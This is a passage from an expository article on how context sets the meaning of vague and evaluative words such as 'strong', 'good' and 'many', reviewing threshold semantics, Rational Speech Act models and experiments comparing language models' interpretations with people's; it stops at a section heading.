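# Empirical tests of how language models interpret vague and evaluative words

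## How context settles what vague and evaluative words mean

Many ordinary words, such as "strong" and "reasonable", are matters of degree, and speakers use them without having agreed exactly where each one starts to apply. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers have long studied how listeners interpret such words. In recent years, researchers have also tested how language models interpret them and compared the models' answers with people's.

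When a friend coming out of a cinema says "The film was good", the listener has to work out how good a film must be for this friend to call it good. She will probably also conclude that the film was not excellent, though the friend didn't say so. And she may wonder whether the friend liked it at all, or was just being kind because she had picked it. She can get one of these inferences right and another wrong, for example if she knows the friend's standards exactly but doesn't realize the friend is being kind.

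### Thresholds and comparison classes

"Good" and "strong" are gradable adjectives, meaning they apply to a greater or lesser degree. The usual analysis gives each adjective a scale, such as length or price, and a threshold θ, the degree a thing must exceed for the word to apply in a given context. Sometimes the sentence supplies the threshold. Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention*, give the examples "two meters long" and "longer than this knife", which anyone can check by measuring. "That pole is long" leaves the threshold to context, so the same two-metre pole may count as long beside shorter poles but not beside longer ones.

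Many expressions depend on context but are easy to interpret. When a ranger at the gate of an Indiana state park asks "Are you a resident?", every visitor knows which state he means. The threshold for applying a vague word such as "long" is different because it stays uncertain even when everyone has all the facts. Xiang and colleagues imagine a garden shop that sells poles from 1 to 3 metres long, in one-centimetre steps, each marked with its length. A customer would call some of them long and others not long, but would be unwilling to say either about some in between. These are borderline cases, where competent speakers hesitate or disagree over whether a vague word applies. The course notes *Vague gradable adjectives* make the same point with coffee, which is not expensive at $1.50 a pound and is expensive at $20, but is hard to classify at $9.25.

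Borderline cases distinguish vagueness from ambiguity. An ambiguous expression has two or more distinct meanings. In an example from *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021), "The boxes are heavy" can mean that each box is heavy or that the whole stack is. A listener can resolve the ambiguity by asking, but once she knows that the speaker means each box, she still does not know how many kilograms make a box heavy.

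Égré and Spector (2024) argue in *Explaining vague language* that vagueness lies in what a word means, not just in people using it inconsistently. The truth conditions of "noonish" contain an open parameter, while those of "between 11.56 and 12.04" do not. Their example of inconsistency without vagueness is someone who calls squares "rectangles" on some days and "rhombuses" on others. Both words are precise, and a square is a clear case of each. The point also applies to experiments. If a person or a program gives erratic answers about whether 178 cm is tall, the inconsistency alone is no evidence that they grasp vagueness.

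Some gradable adjectives depend much less on context. "Long", "heavy" and "big" are relative adjectives, whose scales have no natural endpoint. "Straight", "empty" and "bent" are absolute adjectives, which have uses in which the threshold is at the top or bottom of the scale. The two kinds accept different modifiers. "Completely empty" and "slightly bent" are fine, while "completely long" is odd and "slightly long" makes sense mainly as "slightly too long". "Slightly" measures from a minimum, so if the adjective has none, the listener has to supply one, such as the point at which length becomes a nuisance. Context can shift even the endpoints a little. A theatre owner can complain to a band's manager that the house was empty when a few seats were taken, but would mislead a detective with the same words.

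The meaning of a relative adjective depends heavily on the comparison class, the group against which the speaker measures the thing, such as beginners in "strong for a beginner". Even four-year-olds can use comparison classes. In one experiment, they sorted invented creatures called pimwits into tall and short ones by the heights of other pimwits, and ignored creatures with a different name. Identifying the class can be difficult because speakers usually leave it out and most things belong to several. For example, a January day is both a winter day and a day of the year.

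Tessler, Lopez-Brau and Goodman (2017), in *Warm (for winter)*, tested how people infer the comparison class when a speaker leaves it unstated. They told 264 participants, for example, that Tanya lives in Maryland, steps outside in winter and says "It's warm", then asked whether she meant warm relative to other days in winter or to other days of the year. Other items covered the heights of athletes, the prices of kitchen appliances, the lengths of videos and the weights of fruit. Overall, people leaned towards the narrower class, which fits the idea that speakers mean to be informative, since "warm" conveys more about the temperature when the range of candidates is small. In winter, "warm" pointed to the winter reading more strongly than "cold" did, and in summer this pattern reversed. A Maryland winter day is seldom warm by the standards of the whole year, so a listener who assumes the remark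 is true will favour the winter reading. Participants chose between only two paraphrases, so the experiment does not show how many other classes people would consider unprompted.

Researchers disagree about whether a listener needs to know what the speaker intends in order to interpret these words. Lewis (2022), in *Metasemantics without semantic intentions*, argues that the standard for words like "tall" and "rich" comes from whichever comparison class is salient, not from what the speaker intends. In most conversations, the salient class is also the one the speaker intends, so people's everyday success in understanding "tall" is little evidence for either view.

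### What the speaker left unsaid

The inference from "good" to "not excellent" is a scalar implicature, in which a listener takes a weaker word to deny a stronger one. It is part of the sentence's pragmatic reading, which is what a listener takes the speaker to mean. The literal reading is what the words strictly commit the speaker to, and on that reading an excellent film is also a good one. The usual test for an implicature is whether the speaker can take it back without contradiction. "The film was good, in fact excellent" passes this test, but "The film was good, in fact it was not good at all" is a contradiction or a change of mind. The literal meaning of "good" therefore sets only a lower bound, and listeners infer the upper bound by reasoning about the speaker.

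The philosopher Paul Grice described that reasoning. Listeners expect a cooperative speaker to give as much information as the occasion calls for, and a friend who thought the film excellent could easily have said so. The inference should therefore weaken when the speaker may not know whether the stronger claim is true. Scontras and colleagues describe someone who sees a plate of crumbs on John's desk and says that John ate some of the pizza. A listener who knows that the speaker never saw the pizza box has little reason to conclude that John left any. But people sometimes draw the inference even when background knowledge makes it implausible. Scontras and colleagues recount an experiment by Judith Degen and colleagues in which participants read that someone threw 15 marbles into a pool and that an onlooker said "Some of the marbles sank". Participants tended to conclude that some had not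 sunk, even though marbles always sink. People also draw scalar implicatures far more often from some word pairs than from others, a finding known as scalar diversity.

### Why "good" is harder than "tall"

"Good" also differs from "tall" in being an evaluative word, one that expresses approval or disapproval. Philosophers call words like "good", "bad" and "wrong" thin, because they evaluate but describe hardly anything. Someone who hears that a film, a knife or a deed was good learns that it met some standard, but very little about what it was like. Thick words such as "cruel", "brave" and "generous" both evaluate and describe. A cruel act involves suffering and someone's willingness to inflict it, and a speaker who calls it cruel normally condemns it. Philosophers disagree over whether that condemnation is part of what "cruel" means or something that listeners infer. "Reasonable" has more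 descriptive content than "good" and less than "cruel".

Facts largely settle whether someone is "tall". Two people who agree on a woman's height and on the group to compare her with have little left to argue about except where to draw the line in borderline cases, and often neither cares. But two people can agree on everything that happens in a film, compare it with the same other films, and still seriously disagree over whether it was "good", because one gives more weight to the strong acting and the other to the weak plot. People rely on values to build the scale, by deciding which features count and how much, and again to set the threshold on it. How much precaution makes care "reasonable" depends on how much inconvenience one person ought to accept to spare another a risk. A survey of how much care people usually take can't settle that, since a whole trade can be careless. A thick word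 such as "cruel" narrows the choice of features, since cruelty at least involves suffering, but it leaves open how much suffering is too much and what would excuse it.

### A listener who reasons about a speaker

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model is a probabilistic version of Grice's idea, in which a listener infers meaning by reasoning about why a speaker chose those words. Suppose that a film is either merely good or excellent, that both are equally likely beforehand, and that the friend can say "good" (true in both cases) or "excellent" (true only in one). A literal listener who hears "good" gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, while one who hears "excellent" is certain the film is excellent. In the simplest version of the model, a friend who thinks the film is excellent therefore says "excellent" twice as often as "good", because it is twice as likely to lead the literal listener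 to the truth. This friend says "good" with probability 1/3, whereas a friend who thinks the film is merely good always says "good". A pragmatic listener who hears "good" compares these two probabilities and concludes with probability 3/4 that the film is merely good. The listener still gives a probability of 1/4 to the film being excellent, which is why the friend can add "in fact excellent".

That version treats word meanings as fixed. For vague adjectives, Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed in 2013 that the listener infers the threshold and the true degree together. Here s is the true degree (how strong the person is), u is the utterance, θ is the threshold, and P(s) and P(θ) are the listener's prior beliefs about degrees and thresholds. In notation slightly adapted from Scontras and colleagues, the model has three layers.

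Literal listener: L₀(s | u, θ) ∝ P(s) if u is true of s given θ, and 0 otherwise

Speaker: S₁(u | s, θ) ∝ exp(α · [ln L₀(s | u, θ) − C(u)])

Pragmatic listener: L₁(s, θ | u) ∝ S₁(u | s, θ) · P(s) · P(θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one computes the right-hand side for every option and then rescales the results to probabilities that sum to 1. "Strong" is true of s when s is greater than θ. C(u) is a penalty for saying u, for instance for the effort it takes, and α is the speaker's rationality, or how reliably she picks the most useful utterance. Without θ, these are the equations of the basic model. The comparison class enters through P(s). Strength is distributed differently among beginners than among weightlifters, so the same "strong" leads to different conclusions. Later extensions give the speaker additional goals, for instance being polite.

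In a small example of the mechanism, strength takes the values 1, 2 and 3, with prior probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The threshold is 0, 1 or 2, each equally likely. The speaker either says "strong" or says nothing, neither option has a cost, and α is 1. Silence leaves the literal listener's prior unchanged. "Strong" has the following effects.

| Threshold θ | Literal listener's probabilities for strengths 1, 2, 3 after "strong" | Speaker's chance of saying "strong" at strengths 1, 2, 3 |
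| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 1 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 4/7, 4/7 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 4/5 |

At θ = 1 and strength 2, "strong" gives the literal listener probability 2/3 for the truth and silence gives 1/2, so the speaker says "strong" with probability 2/3 divided by the sum of the two, which is 4/7. The pragmatic listener multiplies each strength's prior by the speaker's probabilities of saying "strong", summed over the thresholds. (Each threshold has the same factor of 1/3, so it drops out.) Strength 1 gets 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125, strength 2 gets 1/2 × (1/2 + 4/7) = 0.536, and strength 3 gets 1/4 × (1/2 + 4/7 + 4/5) = 0.468. Rescaled to sum to 1, these are about 0.11, 0.47 and 0.41. The listener now expects a higher strength on average, although she was never told the threshold. Her probabilities for thresholds 0, 1 and 2 also change, from 1/3 each to about 0.44,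 0.38 and 0.18.

Most of that shift has little to do with reasoning about the speaker. A listener who assumed only that "strong" was true under some threshold would arrive at 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375. The speaker's choices start to matter when the model penalizes utterances, because the speaker then avoids saying things that would be true of everyone. With a rationality of 3 and an utterance cost of 2 for "strong", the same example gives about 0.02, 0.10 and 0.88. Depending on these two parameters, the model can treat "strong" as anything from weak to nearly conclusive evidence for the top of the scale. No theory fixes their values in advance, and researchers choose them to fit the data.

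### How well such models fit people

Xiang and colleagues tested the Lassiter–Goodman model, and a rival by Ciyang Qing and Michael Franke, against human judgments. In the rival model, speakers and listeners share a convention about thresholds that on average helps listeners guess the right degree, rather than working out a threshold each time. The test used 21 adjectives and 48 sets of five pictures, such as five candles of increasing height.

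Both models need a prior, so 97 people first picked the "most likely" picture in each set without seeing an adjective. Another 116 people saw a sentence such as "It is tall" and ticked every picture that it appropriately described, which the researchers treated as a judgment of truth. A further 135 people read that a speaker had seen a candle and said that it was tall, then guessed which of the five candles it was. Their guesses measure what the adjective communicates. The models predict these guesses directly, but to predict the truth judgments they also need the assumption that people accept the sentence in proportion to the probability that the picture's degree reaches the threshold.

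Over all items, the correlation score between predictions and responses (1 would be a perfect match) on what the adjective communicates was 0.78 for the Lassiter–Goodman model and 0.82 for the Qing–Franke model. Both models scored 0.60 on truth. The pattern is less clear when the results are broken down by type of adjective.

| Adjectives | Lassiter–Goodman: truth | Lassiter–Goodman: communicated | Qing–Franke: truth | Qing–Franke: communicated |
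| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Threshold at maximum ("straight", "empty") | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Threshold at minimum ("bent", "open") | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Relative ("tall", "big") | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The Lassiter–Goodman model predicts communicated degree better than truth only for the top class of adjectives, which includes "straight" and "empty". For relative adjectives, the class that includes "strong", it does better on truth (0.82) than on what people took the speaker to convey (0.69). The Qing–Franke model does about equally well on both. Such models do capture communication better than truth on average, but that average is a poor guide to "strong".

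People's truth judgments for absolute adjectives were much closer to the predictions of older semantic theories, which put the threshold for "straight" at the top of the scale. The researchers therefore built a hybrid model that combined the Qing–Franke predictions with thresholds they inferred from the truth judgments. It fitted people's guesses far better than the Qing–Franke model for relative and minimum adjectives, and about equally well for maximum ones. I would not rely on the size of that gain, because the researchers chose the mixing weight by searching for a good fit to those same guesses.

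The priors are also a weak point. When the researchers asked a new group to rate every picture with a slider instead of picking the most likely one, the resulting priors were nearly flat and no longer distinguished one type of adjective from another. Xiang and colleagues kept the priors from the picking task, which matched the theory's predictions, and did not explain the discrepancy. Their adjectives also all described size, shape, surface or fullness, which a participant can see in a picture, and none was evaluative. For "good" or "reasonable", it is not obvious what the five pictures would show or whose ranking to use, so the fit for "tall" is weak evidence that the same calculation describes how people understand "good".

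### Reading an interpretation from a language model

Researchers can test how a language model interprets a word in two ways, which may give different results. Direct probability measurement compares the probabilities the model gives to candidate texts, such as "strong" and "weak" after "She lifts 60 kilograms. For a beginner she is". Prompted judgment means asking the model which interpretation it accepts, as in "Would you call a beginner who lifts 60 kilograms strong?" Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate the difference with grammar. A researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote those words to the model and ask which word is most likely to come next. The second method also tests whether the model can report its own predictions, so a wrong answer may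 reflect a failure to report. In their experiments, on Flan-T5 and GPT-3 and 3.5 models that are now several generations old, direct measurement did as well as prompting or better, and the two methods' results differed more the less the prompt resembled plain word prediction. The experiments covered grammar and plausible word choice, not vague adjectives. Direct measurement also requires access to the probabilities, which companies often withhold, so prompted judgment is the only option for many commercial models.

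## Where models place the threshold of a vague adjective

*Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (Lipkin, Wong and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model's threshold for "strong" with people's by putting both on the same numbered scale. The study tested code-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model that handled both English and program code. The model is long out of date, but the experiment follows the threshold analysis of gradable adjectives unusually closely, and its method raises problems that later tests share.

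### How strong is Jack?

The model first read a short program describing a game of tug-of-war. Each player's strength comes from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, written N(50, 20), so about two thirds of players fall between 30 and 70. Players are sometimes lazy and then pull with half their strength. A team's strength is the sum of its players' efforts, and the stronger team wins. After the program came an instruction to translate English statements into code, and then a statement such as "Jack is strong". The translation has this form:

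(condition (> (strength 'jack) θ))

It means "assume that Jack's strength is above θ". The researchers did not let the model write the translation itself. They filled in θ with 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and read off the probability that the model gave to each of the eleven resulting programs. This is direct probability measurement, with the threshold as the only thing that varies. They then turned the eleven probabilities into a distribution over thresholds:

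P_model(θᵢ) = exp(α · log P(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(α · log P(xⱼ))

Here xᵢ is the program with threshold θᵢ. When α is 1, the formula only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. A larger α sharpens the distribution and a smaller one flattens it. If the model finds a threshold of 60 four times as probable as one of 80, the ratio becomes 16 to 1 at α = 2 and 2 to 1 at α = 1/2. The order of the thresholds never changes. (This α has a similar form to the speaker's rationality in the RSA model, but no speaker appears in this calculation.)

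Lipkin and colleagues asked whether a language model can give roughly the same answer as the RSA listener in one step, without reasoning about the speaker, because it has learned from a great deal of text what people usually mean.

The study used 36 sentences, 18 for each of two experiments. In the first experiment, half of the sentences called Jack "strong" or "not weak", with or without qualifiers such as "pretty" and "very". The other half called him "weak" or "not strong", and the program represented these as his strength being below the threshold θ. Each half also had a control sentence with a precise meaning, "Jack has at least average strength" or "Jack has at most average strength", for which the threshold should be 50.

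The second experiment added three leagues to the program as comparison classes, with mean strengths of 30 for beginners, 50 for intermediates and 70 for professionals. Each sentence described Jack as "very strong" or as having "at least average strength" for a member of one league. Some sentences used the program's name for the league ("beginner"), some used a synonym ("novice"), and some used an indirect description ("someone new to the game").

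Sixty people took part, 30 in each experiment, and the researchers excluded one who reported trouble understanding the task. Participants moved a slider to the threshold they thought each sentence set for Jack's strength. The share of answers at each multiple of ten gives the human distribution, P_human.

There is some evidence that people can report thresholds that fit their own use of a vague adjective. Johnson, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Threshold and Prototype Model for Gradable Adjectives*, asked 98 English speakers questions such as how old a person must be for "old" to be true of them. The participants also classified people of various ages as young or old, and made similar judgments about height, cycling speed and summer temperatures. Thresholds sampled from the reported ones predicted these classifications well, both for the group and for most individuals.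 A rival model, which assigns each case to whichever adjective has the nearer typical example, did almost as well, so people may not consult a threshold when they use these words.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

To compare the model with people, Lipkin and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance. It compares each of two distributions, P and Q, with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = √( [KL(P ‖ M) + KL(Q ‖ M)] / 2 ), where M = (P + Q) / 2

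KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(θ) · log(P(θ) / M(θ)), which measures how poor a substitute M is for P. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no overlap.

Suppose everyone puts the threshold at 50, while the model divides its probability equally between 50 and 60. The average M puts probability 3/4 on 50 and 1/4 on 60. The two divergences from M are 0.415 and 0.208, and the distance is the square root of half their sum, about 0.56.

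For every sentence, the researchers also shuffled the probabilities across the thresholds 10,000 times and remeasured the distance each time. They reported "significant similarity" when the real distance was smaller than nearly all the shuffled ones, after correcting for the number of sentences tested.

By this standard, the model matched people on every "strong" sentence without negation, including the control, and on half of the "not weak" sentences. Of the sentences with "weak" and "not strong", it matched them only on the control. On these sentences it tended to set the threshold too high, so it counted some players as weak whom people did not. It still correctly set a lower threshold for "very weak" than for "weak". In the second experiment, it matched people on 17 of the 18 sentences.

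### What the matches are worth

"Significant similarity" is a weak standard, because shuffling destroys the order of the scale and usually leaves a jagged distribution, with high values scattered among low ones. If people put most thresholds for "strong" between 50 and 70 and the model puts most of its probability between 60 and 80, the model will probably score as more similar than most of the shuffles, even though its thresholds are about ten points higher. A match therefore shows that the model is not placing thresholds at random, but not that it would agree with people about a particular player.

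A failure is hard to interpret too, because the Jensen-Shannon distance treats the eleven thresholds as unrelated categories. If everyone answered 20 and the model put all its probability on 30, the distance would be 1, the same as if it had chosen 100. A model that understood "weak" but set the threshold one step too high could therefore fail. And if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, shuffling them would change nothing, so no model could pass. A measure that accounts for how far apart the thresholds are, such as the difference between the two averages in points of strength, would be easier to interpret.

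The fitted α also weakens the comparison. For each sentence, the researchers chose the α that brought the model closest to people's answers on the other 17 sentences. They didn't use the answers to the sentence being tested, and α cannot move the model's peak, so the test isn't circular. But the width of the model's distribution depends partly on human data, so the experiment cannot show that the model by itself was as uncertain as people are. The two widths also measure different things. Each participant gave one threshold per sentence, so the human width reflects disagreement among people, while the model's width reflects the uncertainty of a single system.

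The score of 17 out of 18 includes nine control sentences, such as "at least average strength for a beginner", whose threshold is the league's mean, a number stated in the program the model was given. All nine matched. The other nine sentences said "very strong", and eight of them matched, with the one miss among the allusions. Eight out of nine is the better measure of how the model handled a vague word, and it is still a good result. The model had to connect "someone new to the game" with the beginners' league, ignore the means of the other two leagues, and set a threshold somewhat above the beginners' mean.

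The model had trouble with negation even though the program had already settled the direction. For "not strong", every candidate put Jack's strength below some number, and the model only had to give more weight to the right numbers. People don't treat "not strong" simply as "anywhere below the threshold for strong", and the same is true of words for probability. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier surveys in which people put numbers on such words. "Not likely" is about 21% in the pooled data, while two of the older surveys put "likely" at about 70%, so many events that fall short of "likely" are still well above "not likely". Lipkin and colleagues suggest that people may work out such combinations on the spot, whereas the model relied on patterns it had already learned, but they did not test that explanation.

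The experiment covered one adjective, one game and one model. A few searches of the preprint server arXiv in October 2026 found no replication on a model from 2025 or 2026, though one may have appeared elsewhere. The nearest recent work is on words for probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 commercial and open models to put numbers on 11 expressions such as "likely" and "possible", once with a number alone and once with an explanation. The models generally gave higher probabilities than people do. Their answers varied most for "possible", which studies of people have also found hard to tie to a stable number. The study measured the typical value of each expression, not the point at which it starts to apply, so it doesn't show whether newer models place the threshold of "strong" where people do. A test of that threshold would also be hard to adapt to "reasonable", which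 has no numbered scale and is discussed in a later section.

### "Very tall", "slightly tall" and "not very tall"

*MASP* (Gao, Ding and Liu, 2025) presents a larger and more recent test, the Modifier-Adjective Scale Probe, which varies the words around the adjective. It has 80,000 questions, split equally between Chinese and English. Each question begins with two fixed points, for example that a 120 cm plant is tall and an 80 cm plant is short. It then asks whether this entails that a plant of another height is tall, very tall, slightly tall and so on. The heights run from 60 to 140 cm in steps of 2 cm. The fixed points give the model a rough comparison class, so its main task is to place the threshold between or around them.

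The modifiers were "somewhat", "slightly", "relatively", "really", "very" and "extremely", and each adjective also appeared without a modifier. Gao and colleagues ran the test on eleven models, most from 2024 or earlier. For the questions without negation, they also collected answers from 40 people in English and 80 in Chinese.

They then correlated each model's share of "entailment" answers at each height with people's answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly. The table shows a selection of the results. A dash means that the model never answered "entailment", so no correlation could be calculated.

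| Model | English: no modifier | English: "very" | English: "slightly" | Chinese: no modifier | Chinese: "very" | Chinese: "slightly" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | – | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
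| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | – | – | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Gao and colleagues report that models with higher scores on general benchmarks tended to resemble people more closely. The English results include exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had a higher correlation than DeepSeek-R1 for every form of the adjective but did far worse than it in Chinese. For all eleven models, the published English figures for "somewhat" are identical to those for the unmodified adjective. That looks like a copying error, so the table leaves "somewhat" out.

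Correlations are a blunt tool for finding thresholds. Two curves that both rise with height correlate strongly even if one starts to rise 10 cm later. To get at the threshold itself, Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to the share of "entailment" answers at each height x:

f(x) = A / (1 + exp(B(x − C))) + amp · exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

The first part is an S-shaped curve. A sets its maximum, which the researchers interpret as confidence, B sets its steepness, and C sets its midpoint, which they take as the threshold. The second part is a bump of size amp, centred on μ, with width σ. It allows acceptance to peak in the middle of the scale, as it might for "slightly tall". C is the height at which the S-shaped part reaches half its maximum. The researchers describe it as the height at which acceptance passes one half, which is true only if A is 1 and the bump adds nothing there.

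The threshold rose with stronger modifiers for both people and models, so the models applied a stricter standard for "extremely tall" than for "tall". People's thresholds changed abruptly between one or two pairs of neighbouring modifiers, while the models' changed gradually. People were generally more confident with stronger modifiers, but the models were most confident when the adjective had no modifier.

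People and models differed most clearly on weakening words such as "relatively". People's acceptance of "relatively tall" peaked at a middling height, around 110 cm in the plant example, and then fell. The models' acceptance kept rising, so they accepted the tallest plants most readily. Gao and colleagues conclude that models fail to understand words that weaken an adjective.

But people and models were given different questions. The models judged one height at a time, while people filled in the blanks in "A slightly tall plant is between __ cm and __ cm", which required them to name an upper limit. A participant who writes 100 and 115 excludes a 140 cm plant without being asked about it. A model that judges the 140 cm plant separately can count it as slightly tall, on the reading that anything tall is at least slightly tall. That literal reading is defensible, even if a listener would usually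 take "slightly tall" to mean only slightly tall. "Slightly tall" is also odd English, for the same reason as "slightly long".

The word "entails" in the models' question causes a similar problem with intensifiers such as "very". If a 120 cm plant is tall, it does not strictly follow that a 140 cm plant is very tall. Qwen2.5 72B never accepted "very", "really" or "extremely" in English. The analysis treats this as a missing correlation, but a logician might call it correct. People could not give that answer, because their form was based on the assumption that very tall plants have a range of heights. Giving people the models' question, or giving the models the people's form, would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

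Gao and colleagues checked whether the models' answers depended on the wording of the prompt. On a sample of 500 sentence pairs, five of the models gave nearly the same answers to four versions of the prompt, with agreement between 0.970 and 0.992. However, one version reversed the question and asked whether the premise was true based on the hypothesis. A model that was judging whether one sentence followed from the other should often change its answer when the question is reversed. The high agreement suggests that the models were judging whether the two sentences were consistent with each other, which may be closer to what a test of vagueness needs but is not what the prompt asked for.

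The probe also includes two kinds of negation. "Not very tall" means that a plant falls short of the standard for "very tall", though it may still be tall. "Very not tall", which sounds unnatural in English, strengthens "not tall" and so suggests "very short". The five models that the researchers examined closely distinguished the two. Their acceptance of "not very tall" fell only near the top of the scale, while their acceptance of "very not tall" fell earlier and more steeply.

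The paper's abstract lists negation among the models' failures, but its results section says they show "a clear understanding" of negated modifiers. The researchers compared the models with a theoretical curve and collected no human answers on negation, so neither statement shows how closely the models match people. The 2022 model's failure on "not strong" is older but better evidence on negation, because Lipkin and colleagues asked people about the same sentences.

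### Borderline cases

Variation in where people set a threshold is closely related to hesitation over individual cases. Suppose that a quarter of people set the threshold for "strong" at 40, half set it at 50 and a quarter set it at 60. Then three quarters will call a player with a strength of 55 strong. As strength increases, the share who say "strong" rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and the borderline cases lie on the slope. A model that handles vagueness as people do should therefore have lower confidence in its answers on the slope than at the ends.

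Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme (2021), in *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness*, tested LXMERT, a 2019 model that answers questions about images. They selected yes-or-no questions from two existing datasets about whether something was sunny, cloudy, new, old, adult or young. In one dataset, ten people had answered each question, and the researchers counted an image as borderline if even one of the ten disagreed with the others, which made about half of the examples borderline. For "sunny", the model's accuracy was 99.67% on the clear cases and 69.78% on the borderline ones.

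Some of that drop was inevitable, because if people split six to four over whether a sky is sunny, the "correct" answer is only the majority's, and a model that disagrees has not clearly made a mistake. The model's confidence is more informative. People who could move a slider anywhere between "no" and "yes" put borderline skies near the middle, and they agreed fairly closely about which skies belonged there. LXMERT's answers stayed close to a definite yes or no. Its vocabulary included "partly cloudy" and "overcast", but it gave more than 98% of its probability to "yes" and "no" on every example.

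Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They treated "true" as a vague word and built statements by pairing nouns with right or wrong dictionary definitions. People hesitated over some, such as "a separation is the state of lacking unity". Classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, language models from 2018 and 2019, again gave answers near the extremes.

To measure the difference, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of scores. In the text experiment, the average error was 0.051 for people and 0.326 for random numbers, and the models' errors were about as large as those for random numbers or larger. The comparison favours people because the researchers had sorted the examples by people's average score, not by the models' own scores, and any scores sorted from low to high will fit a rising curve fairly well.

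These models had also learned from examples labelled only yes or no, or true or false, which did little to teach them to express doubt. The result is good evidence that training on forced choices does not by itself produce human-like hesitation. It doesn't show how a current chat model, trained very differently, would classify a half-cloudy sky.

### "Many" and "few"

Vague quantifiers such as "many" and "few" also have thresholds, and unlike adjectives, they have exact counterparts to compare them with. "More than half" means above 50% in every context, while the share that counts as "many" depends on the case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this contrast in *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?* to test the common belief that language models should be good at vague meanings, because they learn how people use words, and bad at exact ones, which require calculation.

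The questions had the form "There are 500 balls. 234 of them are yellow. Are many balls yellow?" Others asked about "few", "more than half" or "less than half", with totals from 10 to 1,000 and ten kinds of object. The researchers recruited 400 people, excluded 38 who failed attention checks, and put the same questions to fifteen models from 2024 or earlier. The threshold for "many" was the lowest share at which most answers were yes, and the threshold for "few" was the highest such share.

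Zhang and colleagues conclude that, contrary to the common belief, the models matched people better on the exact quantifiers than on the vague ones. Their averages only partly support this. The table shows how far the models' thresholds were from people's, as a proportion of the total, so 0.10 means ten percentage points. "Base" models have only been trained to predict text, and "instruction-tuned" models have also been trained to follow instructions.

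| Models | "many" | "few" | "more than half" | "less than half" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open models, base | 0.210 | 0.163 | 0.313 | 0.341 |
| Open models, instruction-tuned | 0.161 | 0.104 | 0.309 | 0.209 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 0.157 | 0.277 | 0.067 | 0.168 |

The GPT models' thresholds were further from people's for "many" than for "more than half", and further for "few" than for "less than half", as the paper says. In its table, both groups of open models were further off on the exact quantifiers than on the vague ones, but its text says that only the small base models broke the pattern. The table or the text is probably wrong, so the general conclusion is uncertain. Either way, the GPT models' threshold for "many" was about 16 percentage points from people's.

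People's threshold for "many" was roughly a constant share of the total, whether there were 20 balls or 1,000. For many of the models, the share fell as the total grew, and GPT-4 showed this clearly for both "many" and "few". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may partly be using a fixed count. A model that used only a fixed count of 100 as its threshold for "many" would require half of 200 balls but a tenth of 1,000.

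English does allow such a reading, as in "many people wrote to complain", where the speaker need not have any total in mind. But the questions stated a total to steer both people and models towards proportions, and people followed that cue more consistently. A language model also used counts in *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), where it translated descriptions of scenes into programs. It translated "only a few" objects as three or fewer, which suits mugs on a table, but a listener would expect an entirely different number for grains of sand.

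Later work has moved to quantities shown in images. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) again found that models use quantifiers differently from people. *VAQUUM* (2025) measured the probabilities that models gave to statements such as "There are a lot of [objects] in the image". With a prompt about the amount, two versions of the image model LLaVA followed human ratings more closely than the other models did. With the prompt "How would you describe the image?", these two versions no longer distinguished between the quantifiers and tended to favour "a lot of" regardless of the image. Their apparent threshold for a vague quantifier therefore depended on whether the prompt was about quantity.

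In all of these tests, the model interprets or judges a description. A later section covers whether a model changes something by a suitable amount when a user says "slightly".

### When "evaluative" does not mean approval

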